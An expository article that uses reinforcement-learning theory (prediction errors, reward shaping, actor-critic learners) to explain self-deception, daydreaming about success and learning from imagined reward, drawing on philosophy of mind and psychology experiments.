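# Self-deception and motivated belief in reinforcement-learning agents

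## What are reward, credit and self-deception in a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies agents that learn by trial and error, and it has older roots in the psychology of animal learning. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward in future. The agent may be a chess program or a robot, and psychologists use the same theory to model animals and people. Self-deception is a much older subject. People sometimes keep a belief because they want it to be true, even though the evidence favors the opposite, and philosophers have long disagreed about how that is possible.

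Reward strengthens whatever came before it, which researchers call reinforcement. Thoughts also come before rewards, and some thoughts are pleasant in themselves. A person can enjoy the prospect of speaking fluent Swahili for years without opening a grammar book. If that pleasure counts as reward, the pleasant thought should become more frequent, and thinking takes less effort than acting. Why, then, doesn't a learner end up imagining success all day and doing nothing? In *Non-instrumental belief is largely founded on singularity* (2010), the psychiatrist George Ainslie wrote that humans, unlike other animals, can excite the reward process in imagination. He saw this ability as a potential threat to their survival because they also overvalue the present. Yet most people still act, and an explanation has to start with what exactly a reward changes inside the learner.

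### Reward, value and prediction error

Take a hungry rat in a straight run, with a start box at one end, a passage in the middle and a food cup at the far end. At each moment the rat can step forward or stay where it is. Reaching the food brings a reward of 10 and ends the trip, and nothing else brings any reward. The rat's policy is its rule for choosing, here a probability of stepping forward from each place. Its return is the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

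R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its worth with each step of delay. The value of a place is the return the agent can expect from there. For a rat that always steps forward, the passage has a value of 10 and the start box has 0.9 × 10, or 9.

A new rat has none of these numbers and must learn them. Many learning programs divide the work between two parts, in the way that *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) summarizes: a critic learns to estimate values, and an actor improves the policy on the basis of those estimates. After every step both parts learn from one quantity, the prediction error:

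δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward on that step, V(s) is the critic's estimate for the place the rat has just left, and V(s′) is its estimate for the place the rat has reached. The error is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the critic had predicted. The critic then adds a fraction of the error to V(s). *A Human-Centered Data-Driven Planner-Actor-Critic Architecture via Logic Programming* (2019) explains that the actor should become more likely to choose that action after a positive error and less likely after a negative one.

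Suppose that the critic starts with zeros everywhere and shifts each estimate by half of the error. The first trips then go like this:

| Trip | Error on entering the passage | Start box value afterwards | Error on reaching the food | Passage value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

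Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions, thoughts or parts of the agent were responsible for a result. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates it with chess, where the reward arrives only at the end (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), although the final move alone cannot have won the game. The prediction error solves the problem one step at a time. In the table, credit for the food reaches the passage on the first trip and the start box on the second. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". In chess, these include what the player chose to look at and which continuation to imagine before a good move, and a rule that strengthens whatever preceded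 a success may strengthen those choices too.

The second trip shows how a daydream could be reinforced. The step into the passage brings no food, but the critic's estimate alone produces an error of 4.5, which makes the actor more likely to repeat the step. Suppose the rat instead stays in the start box and pictures the passage, and the critic responds to the picture as it does to the real passage. The error is again 4.5, and picturing is reinforced exactly as walking is. The critic's estimate is wrong in this case, and later steps without food can begin to correct it.

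The result is different if the picture itself produces reward. Suppose it brings a reward of 1 at every moment the rat sits there. The return is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, against 9 for walking to the cup, so sitting still is the best policy available and the rat makes no error. Its reward is belief-dependent, meaning it depends on what the agent believes or feels and not on what happens in the world.

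The rat in the table is model-free, meaning it acts on stored values and never predicts where a step will lead. A model-based agent also has a world model, which predicts the consequences of each option, and it chooses by comparing these predictions. The word "belief" fits model-based agents best because a world model can be right or wrong about the food cup.

### Skinner on mental behavior

The idea that thoughts obey the same law as movements is older than the mathematics above. The behaviorist psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–90) studied how reinforcement shapes what animals do. If a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on and then gets food, it becomes more likely to press the lever the next time it is hungry and the light is on.

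Skinner's objection to inner states in 1953 was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant" to explaining behavior, although people often remember behaviorism as denying that anything goes on in the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* reconstructs his reasoning with the example of a man who backs away from something because he has classified it as a walrus. For Skinner, the classifying is inner behavior, so the explanation accounts for one piece of behavior by another and leaves the second unexplained. In his view, both need to be explained by the environment and the reinforcements it has supplied.

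In the forum essay *Behaviorism* (2011), Scott Alexander treats thoughts as "mental behavior" that needs explaining like any other behavior. Skinner regarded biological evolution and reinforcement as instances of one principle, selection by consequences, with reinforcement acting within a single life. On this view, a behavior spreads or dies out in a mind according to what follows it, so the mind is something like an ecosystem of competing behaviors, including thoughts. In *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward*, Ainslie (2014) takes a similar view, in which mental processes survive by earning reward and no central self coordinates them.

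It is hard to tell how much of this is true of people. A reinforcer was originally defined as whatever makes a response more frequent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that food may have no visible effect on response frequency even in a hungry animal. The problem is worse for thoughts, since nobody can count them from outside. It largely goes away in a learning program, because a programmer can check whether the actor selects internal steps, such as what to recall or which option to simulate, and whether the prediction error updates those selections. If both are true, the program has mental behavior in Skinner's sense.

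### Deceiving oneself on purpose, or not

Wishful thinking means giving an outcome a higher probability because it is desirable. A motivated belief is one whose strength depends partly on how rewarding it is to hold. An agent deceives itself when it keeps a motivated belief despite contrary evidence that it has or could easily get. Not every philosopher would accept these definitions. Virtually every aspect of self-deception is in dispute, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), and the central dispute is over whether it is intentional.

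The traditional model of self-deception is based on ordinary lying, in which a liar knows the truth and tries to make someone else believe the opposite. If liar and victim are the same person, that person must hold two contradictory beliefs at once, which seems impossible (the static paradox), and must also carry out a trick while knowing what the trick is (the dynamic paradox). Donald Davidson accepted the model despite these paradoxes. The encyclopedia article *Self Deception* illustrates his position with a betrayed husband who believes that his wife is unfaithful, acts in order to come to believe that she is faithful, and for a time believes both. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Davidson responded to the problem by supposing a mind that is "not wholly integrated". A person can then hold two contradictory beliefs without ever believing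 the contradiction itself, so long as something keeps the two beliefs apart. Davidson denied that this requires a second agent inside the person, but it does require a boundary in the mind, and even philosophers who share his view of intention would rather not invent boundaries just to explain self-deception.

Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argued that the boundary is unnecessary because ordinary self-deception is probably not intentional. Mele gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for self-deception: the belief is false; a motive biases how the person treats the relevant data; this biased treatment causes the belief, and not by a fluke; and the person's data better support the opposite belief. None of these conditions requires a plan or prior knowledge of the truth. Mele does not treat the last condition as necessary, because a person can also be self-deceived by collecting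 evidence so selectively that it favors what they wish were true, while better evidence is easily available.

On Mele's view, people can deceive themselves deliberately, but such cases look peculiar. For example, Ike, a forgetful prankster, writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, though he knows he was not. Weeks later, he reads the entry and believes it.

The experiments that Mele cites fit the unintended version well. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave 75 women and 86 men an article alleging that caffeine causes a disease in women that is associated, in its advanced stages, with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link less convincing than the men did, and less convincing than women who consumed little. In a study where the reported hazard was modest, the gap between the two groups of women disappeared. All the readers were given the same text, so the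 threat most likely caused the doubt. Nothing suggests that the women first believed the article and then talked themselves out of it.

George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked subjects to hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told some subjects that a higher tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, told others that a lower one was, and repeated the test. Many subjects shifted in the direction they had been told was healthy, and most denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of those who denied it unconsciously believed that they had tried. Mele replies that the motive and the belief about hearts are enough to explain the shift, and that a hidden belief about having tried adds nothing to the explanation. His reply seems right, although the experiment cannot rule out the hidden belief.

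Mark Johnston (1988), in *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind*, kept more of the traditional picture. He accepted that self-deceivers believe the unwelcome truth at some level, and rejected only the claim that they deceive themselves intentionally. He attributed self-deception instead to a mental tropism, borrowing the biological term for responses such as a plant's growth toward light. On his account, anxiety about the truth sets off a process that ends in the comforting belief. The process serves to reduce the anxiety, but nobody directs it to that end.

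### Selection in place of intention

Reinforcement supplies the kind of mechanism that Mele and Johnston need. In one of Mele's examples, Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died, likes to look at photographs of the two of them playing, and she turns her mind away from memories of his leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. In time she may come to believe, falsely, that he cared for her more than for anyone else. As with the rat, looking at a photograph brings comfort, the prediction error is positive, and she looks again. Turning away from a painful memory brings relief, so that becomes a habit too. She then forms her view of her father from the evidence she attends to, nearly all of which supports this belief. Each act brings its own reward, so she can arrive at the false belief without aiming at it.

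Some philosophers have reached nearly this position without the learning theory. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, holds that people's intentional actions produce their self-deception, though the actions have some other purpose. Anna Elisabetta Galeotti, writing in Pedrini's *Philosophy of Self-Deception* (2012), compares self-deception to money and language, which human action produced without anyone designing them. A learner could also deceive itself in fewer steps than Beth does. If reward adjusts beliefs directly, it strengthens a comforting belief just as it strengthens a lever press, unless the designer trains the world model on accuracy alone.

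Kent Bach, in a commentary printed with Mele's article, objected that a single biased reading of the evidence is not enough for self-deception. The husband in the stock example has to avoid the thought of his wife's affair again and again, because the truth stays "dangerously close at hand". Reinforcement can account for this repetition, since each time the thought returns, he can turn away from it and feel relief, which strengthens the habit of avoiding it.

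Whether a comforting false belief increases an agent's discounted return depends on the discount factor, γ. If the belief brings a reward of 2 now and a loss of 10 five steps later, the discounted loss is 5.9 when γ is 0.9, which outweighs the reward. When γ is 0.7, the discounted loss is only 1.7, so selection favors the belief. Ainslie, in another commentary on Mele, argued that people discount hyperbolically rather than at a constant rate, so they temporarily value a small reward above a larger, later one when the small reward is near. A person can therefore prefer accurate beliefs in general and still choose a false one when its comfort is immediate.

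The philosopher William Talbott raised an objection, retold by Galeotti in Pedrini's collection, that any account of self-deception without intention must answer. If a wish were enough to bend belief, a driver who noticed the brakes failing would come to believe that they were fine, but drivers actually stop and call a garage. Talbott inferred that something must choose when to self-deceive, and that this is an intention. The usual answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Mele and to work on how people test hypotheses, is that people guard against the errors that would harm them most. A man who loves a certain chocolate has little reason to guard against wrongly believing that no exploited farmers produced it, because that error would do him little harm.

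Selection by reward produces the same pattern if credit assignment works. Dismissing a warning about brakes has quick, large consequences that are easy to trace back to the dismissal, so the habit should die out. The chocolate lover's mistake harms the farmers but never affects his own reward. This answer is weakest for fatal errors, since a driver cannot learn from a crash that kills him. He has to learn from near misses, other people's accidents or a world model good enough to predict the crash.

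## Why does imagining success stop being rewarding?

A driver may not survive one mistake about the brakes, but a person can daydream about speaking Swahili every evening for years without much harm. The daydreamer therefore has many chances to learn that imagining the language doesn't lead to speaking it. Scott Alexander has given two seemingly incompatible accounts of this kind of learning, but the arithmetic of prediction errors suggests that each is right about a different stage. In 2011 he argued that pleasant intentions become more frequent because they are pleasant. Two years later he argued that feelings people produce for themselves should reinforce almost nothing.

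### Alexander's two answers

In Alexander's Swahili daydream, his friends ask whether anyone speaks a foreign language. He says he is fluent in Swahili, they don't believe him, and a passing Kenyan gives him the chance to prove it. Imagining this scene is pleasant, and so is intending to learn Swahili, because the intention seems to lead to the scene. Studying would mean long nights with grammar books, and no single hour would bring that moment noticeably closer. Each evening he decides only whether to study for an hour, and he values that hour far more than a chance to impress people months later. Reward strengthens his intention to learn, boredom weakens his studying, and nothing in the brain automatically connects the two, so he doesn't learn Swahili even though he sincerely intends to.

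Alexander also described how experience can make the connection. When he intends to study and doesn't, he feels stupid, and that feeling weakens the empty intention that caused it. The lesson spreads to similar plans, so a later whim to learn Mongolian is already slightly unpleasant. He warned that a person who learns this lesson too thoroughly will never try anything difficult again.

His later essay, *Can You Condition Yourself?* (2013), is about a self-help technique in which people train themselves like laboratory pigeons. A student might promise himself a candy bar for doing his homework. Alexander objected that candy can motivate homework only as much as the student wants candy, and a student who leaves a box of it uneaten in the fridge can't want it very much. He also doubted that the candy would make homework enjoyable in itself. For decades he had sat down with a plate and silverware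 and then eaten something he liked. Yet when he sat at the table and made the motions of eating without food, he felt no pleasure and no urge to continue. His explanation was that the brain learns from surprises. His brain already predicts that moving a fork will lead to food only when he plans to eat, so all those meals didn't make the motion itself rewarding.

The people teaching the technique recommended a "victory gesture" in place of candy. The student sits down to work, pumps his fist, shouts, and pictures himself graduating with honors, and the good feeling is supposed to reinforce sitting down. Alexander thought evolution would have removed any mind in which this worked well. He imagined a caveman who meets a saber-toothed tiger and can feel either fear, which is unpleasant, or happiness, which is pleasant. If feelings reinforced the choice to have them, the caveman would learn to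 feel happy when he saw a tiger, and he would soon be eaten.

A commenter, Divia, objected that conditioning doesn't work this way. The tiger triggers the fear, the caveman runs, and getting away reinforces the running. That seems right about the tiger, since people probably don't choose to feel fear. But it doesn't settle the case of the fist pump, because people do choose to do that. Divia believed that self-produced feelings reinforce behavior all the time, and described reinforcing plugging in her phone with happy thoughts about how grateful she would be later.

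The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that evolution can't have removed every way for an animal to reward itself, because masturbation is very common. Alexander replied that masturbation is not purely mental and that people don't do it while a tiger is attacking. He added that it tempts some people so much that they seek help to stop, which nobody needs for victory gestures. Finally, he called it a by-product. Sex has to be pleasant, so the genitals have to be sensitive, and dexterous hands later made that sensitivity easy to exploit. Gwern answered that a fist pump isn't purely mental either, and that other animals masturbate, some without using hands, so evolution has had plenty of time to remove the behavior.

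Gwern has the stronger argument about evolution, but the two acts still supply different parts of the prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Touch supplies reward, r, because it produces a pleasant sensation whatever the person expects to follow. A victory gesture or a daydream about Swahili mostly supplies V(s′), an estimate that the critic can correct.

### What a daydream earns

Suppose that an agent moves between two states. One is a neutral state, which stands for ordinary life, and its value stays at 0. The other is a daydream, which the critic first values at 0.8 because it resembles a real success. Neither state brings any reward. To keep the sums simple there is no discounting, so γ is 1. The errors on the first visit are:

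Entering the daydream: δ = 0 + 0.8 − 0 = +0.8

Leaving it with nothing: δ = 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8

The first error strengthens the decision to start daydreaming. The second corrects the critic's estimate of the daydream's value. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate moves by half of the error, to 0.4, so the first error is half as large the next time the agent daydreams.

| Visit | Error on entering | Error on leaving | Daydream's value afterwards | Total reinforcement for starting |
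|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| After many | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The decision to daydream receives a total of 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + … = 1.6 units of reinforcement. Alexander's 2011 essay describes the top of the table, where the intention is still new and pleasant, and his 2013 essay describes the bottom, where the brain has learned exactly what follows from it.

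The total reinforcement from imagining success is the first estimate divided by the critic's learning rate. With a first estimate of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1, the agent would receive 8 units of reinforcement before the effect died out. A slow critic can therefore leave the agent with a strong habit of daydreaming, even though imagining success eventually stops being rewarding.

The −0.8 also affects the wrong action. In the simplest actor-critic program, each error changes only the agent's tendency to repeat the action it has just taken, which here was leaving the daydream. The agent therefore becomes more likely to start a daydream and less likely to stop one, and nothing directly reverses the 1.6. Many programs avoid this with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that lets a later error affect those actions too. If the decision to start receives 90% of the error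 on leaving, its total falls from 1.6 to 0.16. Alexander's feeling of stupidity has the same function, because it affects the earlier intention.

Without discounting, the critic learns nothing while the agent stays in the daydream, because the error at each moment is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the error is 0.72 − 0.8 = −0.08, so the estimate falls slowly even if the agent never leaves.

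Fixing the neutral state's value at 0 also affects the result. If the critic updates both states at a rate of 0.5, the errors on entering the daydream shrink faster, from 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.05. But both values then settle at about 0.53, although neither state has ever brought a reward. The agent no longer has a reason to prefer daydreaming, but it overvalues the neutral state until discounting or some other experience corrects it.

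### Bonuses that cancel out

The errors on entering and leaving sum to zero on every visit, and a well-known theorem generalizes this. Programmers often add bonus rewards to help an agent learn faster, a practice known as reward shaping. The danger is that the agent will pursue the bonuses in place of the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it has this form:

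F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ (phi) is the potential, a number that the programmer attaches to each state. The agent gains the potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the short proof. Along a path from state s₀ to state s_T, all the potentials in between cancel, which leaves

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where G is the return without the bonuses and G′ is the return with them. The agent's behavior has no influence on where it starts, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The term for the final state shrinks to nothing on an endless path if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best one remains the best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the potential as "credit" assigned to a state, which is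 then missing from the return of any path that starts there.

If a daydream has a potential of 0.8 and γ is 0.9, entering it brings a bonus of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Leaving it one step later brings a penalty of 0.8, which is also 0.72 after discounting, so the two cancel.

The last two terms of the prediction error, γV(s′) − V(s), have the same form as this bonus, with the critic's estimate as the potential. An agent reinforced by its own estimates is in effect giving itself this bonus, which cannot make daydreaming the best policy, however large it is. The theorem does not cover how quickly a learner finds the best policy, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this speed depends on the potential. The 1.6 units of wasted reinforcement delay learning in this way.

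Unlike the potentials of 1999, a critic's estimates change during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee is for a fixed potential. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that vary over time. In the daydream, the order of events preserves the cancellation. The agent loses the full 0.8 when it leaves, and the critic lowers its estimate to 0.4 only afterward. If the critic lowered it first, the agent would lose only 0.4 on leaving and would end with a net gain.

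### Where the correction fails

The argument assumes that the daydream itself gives no reward. Suppose instead that each visit brings a pleasure of 0.3, which counts as reward. The first error on leaving is then 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The critic's estimate falls to 0.55, then to 0.425, and settles at 0.3. From then on, entering the daydream produces an error of +0.3 every time, as long as ordinary life has a value of 0. The critic's estimate is now correct, as it is for the rat that receives reward for picturing food, so more experience won't stop the daydreaming. Masturbation is another example. In all these cases, the agent will stop only if something else gives more reward.

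The theorem also doesn't cover this kind of bonus, because the agent keeps the 0.3 when it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that, without assumptions about the environment, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

The correction also fails if the critic cannot distinguish imagined success from real success. Suppose it has a single estimate for applause, real applause gives a reward of 0.8, and half of the agent's applause is imaginary. Each daydream lowers the estimate and each real success raises it, so it stays around 0.4. Entering a daydream therefore keeps producing an error of about +0.4, and the agent undervalues real applause by half. The critic needs a feature that separates imagined from real success, such as a memory of having started the scene deliberately. Most people have such a feature for their daydreams, but a program that treats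 simulated experience as real lacks one.

The −0.8 of disappointment occurs when the agent returns to ordinary life with nothing to show for the daydream. That may never happen if the goal has no deadline, such as an intention to learn Swahili "someday." Similarly, the shaping theorem's guarantee holds for tasks that never end or that end in an absorbing state (one the agent cannot leave), and the potential must be zero in any final state. If training runs always stopped after ten steps, an agent daydreaming at step ten would keep its 0.8, so a policy of ending every run in a daydream would look better than it is.

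In other cases the disappointment does come, but the agent blames something other than the daydream. The dreamer may decide that the textbook was bad or that it was a busy month. He then thinks less of textbooks, and the daydream stays as attractive as before. The person who gives up Mongolian because he failed to learn Swahili makes the opposite mistake by blaming every ambitious plan for the failure of one.

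### Experiments on self-reward

If self-made rewards are as weak as Alexander suspected, people who promise themselves treats should change their behavior very little. He found evidence on this under the obscure name "self-consequation", mostly from the 1970s and 1980s. In one study, rewarding studying with candy helped only when other people were present to keep the students honest. Another study found some benefit, according to its abstract.

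Hayes, Munt and colleagues (1986), in *The effect of feedback and self reinforcement instructions on studying performance*, tested which part of self-reinforcement improves studying. Self-reinforcement helped only when students also received feedback from outside. With feedback, it helped whether or not students had set a rule for earning the reward or judged themselves by it. Goal-setting seemed to be what helped. This casts doubt on the idea that the reward itself reinforces anything, since the reward should matter most when students have to earn it.

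In *Do Self-Incentives Change Behavior?*, Brown, Smith and colleagues (2017) reviewed trials that isolate the effect of self-incentives. They distinguished a self-incentive, a plan to reward oneself later for success, from a self-reward, which a person is prompted to give after succeeding. Programs for losing weight or quitting smoking often use one or the other, but nearly always combined with several other techniques. From 1,400 papers, the reviewers found ten trials of self-incentives that met their criteria. Seven of these, with 1,161 participants in total, reported enough data to calculate an effect.

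The pooled effect was 0.17 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.29. At that size, a randomly chosen person with a self-incentive would do better than one without about 55% of the time. The effect is probably real but small. It doesn't show that rewards people give themselves reinforce the behavior that came before, because a plan can also work by reminding people of a goal. Trials of self-reward would be more relevant to that question, but Brown and colleagues found no eligible ones.

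### Experiments on imagined reward

Imagining success could also do harm without reinforcing anything, by making effort seem unnecessary. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) tested this in four experiments with American students. In the first, 164 women spent three minutes writing a positive daydream about wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then continued the daydream for another three minutes, while the others wrote about whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when the body prepares for effort, fell by 1.73 mmHg in the women who only fantasized and rose by 0.23 mmHg in those who questioned the fantasy.

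The second experiment was closer to Alexander's student at his desk. Fifty students who expected to write an essay for a $200 prize first imagined either winning it or things going badly. Those who imagined winning rated their energy at 2.18 on a five-point scale, against 2.75 for the others. In the third experiment, students either imagined an ideal week or wrote down their thoughts about the week ahead. Those who imagined an ideal week felt less energetic afterwards, and seven days later they rated their accomplishments at 5.74 out of 7, against 6.57 in the other group. The last experiment made half of its 80 students thirsty. Fantasies lowered blood pressure more when they addressed the more pressing need, which was a drink for the thirsty students and a good grade for the rest.

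Kappes and Oettingen explain the results as "mental attainment", in which a person who has enjoyed imagining a success relaxes as if it had already happened. In actor-critic terms, this resembles a failure to distinguish imagined from real success. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. The effects were small, and several only just reached statistical significance. In the third experiment, 6 of the 23 students in the fantasy group never returned for the second session, compared with 3 of 26 in the control group, and the students judged their own accomplishment. None of the experiments measured whether people daydreamed more afterwards, so they bear on the harm daydreaming does, not on whether it is reinforced.

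Other work by Oettingen and her colleagues suggests that the disappointment does arrive eventually. PsyPost's *Positive fantasies about the future predict symptoms of depression* describes four studies, using questionnaires and diaries, in which people with more positive fantasies tended to have fewer depressive symptoms at the time but more later. This order matches that of a daydream, which brings a gain when it starts and a loss when it ends, although a correlation over time could have many other causes.

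In the experiments of *Imaginative Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Samuel Gershman and colleagues, people made sequences of choices. Imagining a path made them more likely to take it, even when it was a poor one. The bias was related to how much reward they expected along the path. A learning model could reproduce it by adding a bonus to imagined rewards. Such a bonus may persist after the imagining ends, so it could mislead a learner until something contradicts it. Feedback made the bias much weaker, as expected if it comes from a mistaken estimate that experience can correct.

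*Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that people can learn from imagined events. Forty-nine people listed acquaintances, and the researchers selected six whom each participant neither particularly liked nor disliked. On each of 96 trials in a brain scanner, the participant chose between two of these acquaintances, trying to pick the one who would bring the more pleasant scene. The participant then read a sentence describing a scene, such as the acquaintance wishing them a happy birthday or returning their bike broken, and imagined it for eight seconds. Two of the acquaintances came with pleasant scenes 80% of the time and two others 30% of the time. The remaining two never appeared in the task and served as a comparison.

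Participants learned to choose the acquaintances with the better scenes, and afterwards they also liked them more. The researchers modeled this learning with an equation that resembles the critic's:

δ = r − Q, and then Q increases by αδ

Q is the value of the acquaintance, α is the learning rate, and r is the participant's rating of how pleasant the imagined scene was, reduced to 0 or 1. Q starts at 0.5, so at a learning rate of 0.5 one pleasant scene raises it to 0.75. This model fitted the choices of 32 of the 49 participants better than any alternative model, including one that simply repeats earlier choices. Its prediction errors also correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to prediction errors about real rewards.

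The choices alone are weak evidence, because the task was to find pleasant scenes and participants could do that by remembering which names came with nice sentences. The change in liking is harder to explain this way, although pairing a name with pleasant words might be enough to cause it. To address this, Dabas and colleagues used brain activity to estimate how vividly people imagined each scene. For the acquaintances with mostly pleasant scenes, more vivid scenes felt more strongly good or bad. This supports a role for imagination but does not rule out the effect of the words.

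The equation has no term for the daydream ending without a real reward. Its reward term, r, is the pleasantness of the scene, so the learner treats the imagined birthday greeting as a reward it has received, and Q settles near the proportion of pleasant scenes. Learning stops when the scene is no longer surprising, but the acquaintance keeps a higher value than before. This is a human example of pleasure counting as reward, and it limits Alexander's claim that self-made feelings shouldn't reinforce. However, the experimenters wrote the scenes, so the participants could not give themselves a pleasant one whenever they liked.

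People did not come to like acquaintances less after imagining mostly neutral or unpleasant scenes with them. Dabas and colleagues suggest that these scenes were less vivid and not negative enough, or that repeatedly imagining anyone makes that person a little more likable, which hid the decline. They still warn that learning from imagined events without outside correction may help maintain anxiety and depression, in which people learn faster from bad outcomes. Participants gave their second ratings in the same session, before they could meet the acquaintances again, so it is unknown how quickly an ordinary conversation would undo the extra liking.

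## Is knowing that an action is rewarded the same as being reinforced to take it?

People don't get hooked on a drug by imagining the high, even though they may come to like an acquaintance more by imagining birthday greetings. In *Basics of Human Reinforcement* (2011), Scott Alexander asked why he couldn't become addicted to heroin just by thinking about it, when he knew it was extremely enjoyable. He was similarly puzzled that most smokers don't quit when a doctor tells them to, but many quit after a first heart attack, although they learn little from it that the doctor hadn't already told them.

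Alexander considered the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people try out actions in an inner environment before trying them in the real one. Brain scans gave this some support. People who had stayed out of a simulated stock market that then rose showed a reinforcement signal, almost as if they were imagining they had invested and won. But Alexander didn't see why a mind that learned this way would be so hard to motivate. He preferred what he called a wild guess, that a doctor's warning forms a weak connection in the brain between smoking and cancer, and only a little motivation can travel along it.

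A commenter, Vladimir_M, pointed out that smokers who swear they can't quit will obey a smoking ban backed by a modest fine, even if they have never paid one. Words alone can therefore change behavior quickly, and the weak-link theory has to explain why warnings about fines do this and warnings about cancer don't. Vladimir_M's answer for heroin was that anyone can picture an emaciated addict, but nobody can picture the high from a description. Another commenter, pjeby, predicted from this that smokers should quit more often if someone they know has had lung cancer.

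A third, jimmy, thought that Alexander could become addicted by thought alone if he really wanted to. MixedNuts replied that a person who merely wanted the addiction would spend the day on Reddit, remember that he was supposed to inject heroin, and decide to set a timer next time. Addicts don't behave that way. The joke is more useful than the theories because it distinguishes a reason to take heroin from the craving that heroin produces.

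### Being told and being rewarded

The same difference appears in very small learning programs. Suppose that an agent can press lever A or lever B. A simple policy-gradient learner, which is a common kind of model-free program, stores one number for each lever, a and b. It presses A with probability

π(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Both numbers start at 0, so the probability is 0.5. The learner presses A and receives a reward of 1. Its learning rule then raises a and lowers b by the same amount:

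step size × reward × π(B) = 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2

Now a is 0.2 and b is −0.2, so π(A) is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 0.60. Another rewarded press raises it to 0.67, and one more to 0.73.

Suppose instead that, before its first press, the agent gets a reliable message that A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. The policy-gradient learner's π(A) stays at 0.5, because its rule updates only from an action and the reward that followed, and it hasn't pressed anything yet. A model-based planner adds the message to its world model, predicts the reward for each action, and presses A every time.

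If a later message says the levers have swapped, the planner switches to B at once. The other learner, after its three rewarded presses, still presses A 73% of the time. Pressing A without a reward doesn't weaken the habit, because a reward of 0 makes the whole update 0. The learner changes only when it happens to press B and is rewarded.

That last quirk comes from leaving out a baseline, an amount that many programs subtract from the reward before they update. The baseline is often the critic's estimate, and the difference is then a prediction error. If the critic predicts a reward of 1, the error is 0 and a rewarded press of A isn't reinforced. So if the message could reach the critic, knowing about the reward would reduce the reinforcement.

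Animals probably use both model-free and model-based learning, as Dayan and Berridge argued in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014). The two usually agree, since an animal that has received a reward has also had a chance to learn what brings it. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to give the animal that knowledge without the reward.

### Estes and the cards that never paid

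The psychologist William Estes studied this question with students. Most researchers on human learning at the time took for granted Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which says that a reward directly and automatically strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. In *Reinforcement in Human Learning* (1967), Estes argued that people might instead simply learn what leads to what, and use that knowledge when they next have to choose.

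In his first test, two groups of 24 students memorized 12 pairs, each made of two letters and two digits. One group saw the right answer immediately after every attempt. The other alternated between studying the whole list and taking a test with no feedback, so a student who answered correctly had to wait more than a minute to find out. Both groups saw the pairs equally often. Under the law of effect, being right strengthens a response, so immediate feedback should help. Instead, the students who got it needed 8.96 trials on average to learn the list, against 7.71 for the others, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

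Estes and his colleagues then held the rewards constant and varied the information. Students chose between two responses to each of 25 items and earned points worth money. One response might pay 1 point and the other 8. Some students saw only what their own choice had paid, and they learned faster when the two payments were further apart, as Thorndike would have predicted. Other students also saw what the rejected response would have paid. The size of the difference didn't affect how fast they learned, and they learned about twice as fast as the first group (a rate of 0.21 against 0.10), as one would expect if they were learning from information, since they had twice as much of it.

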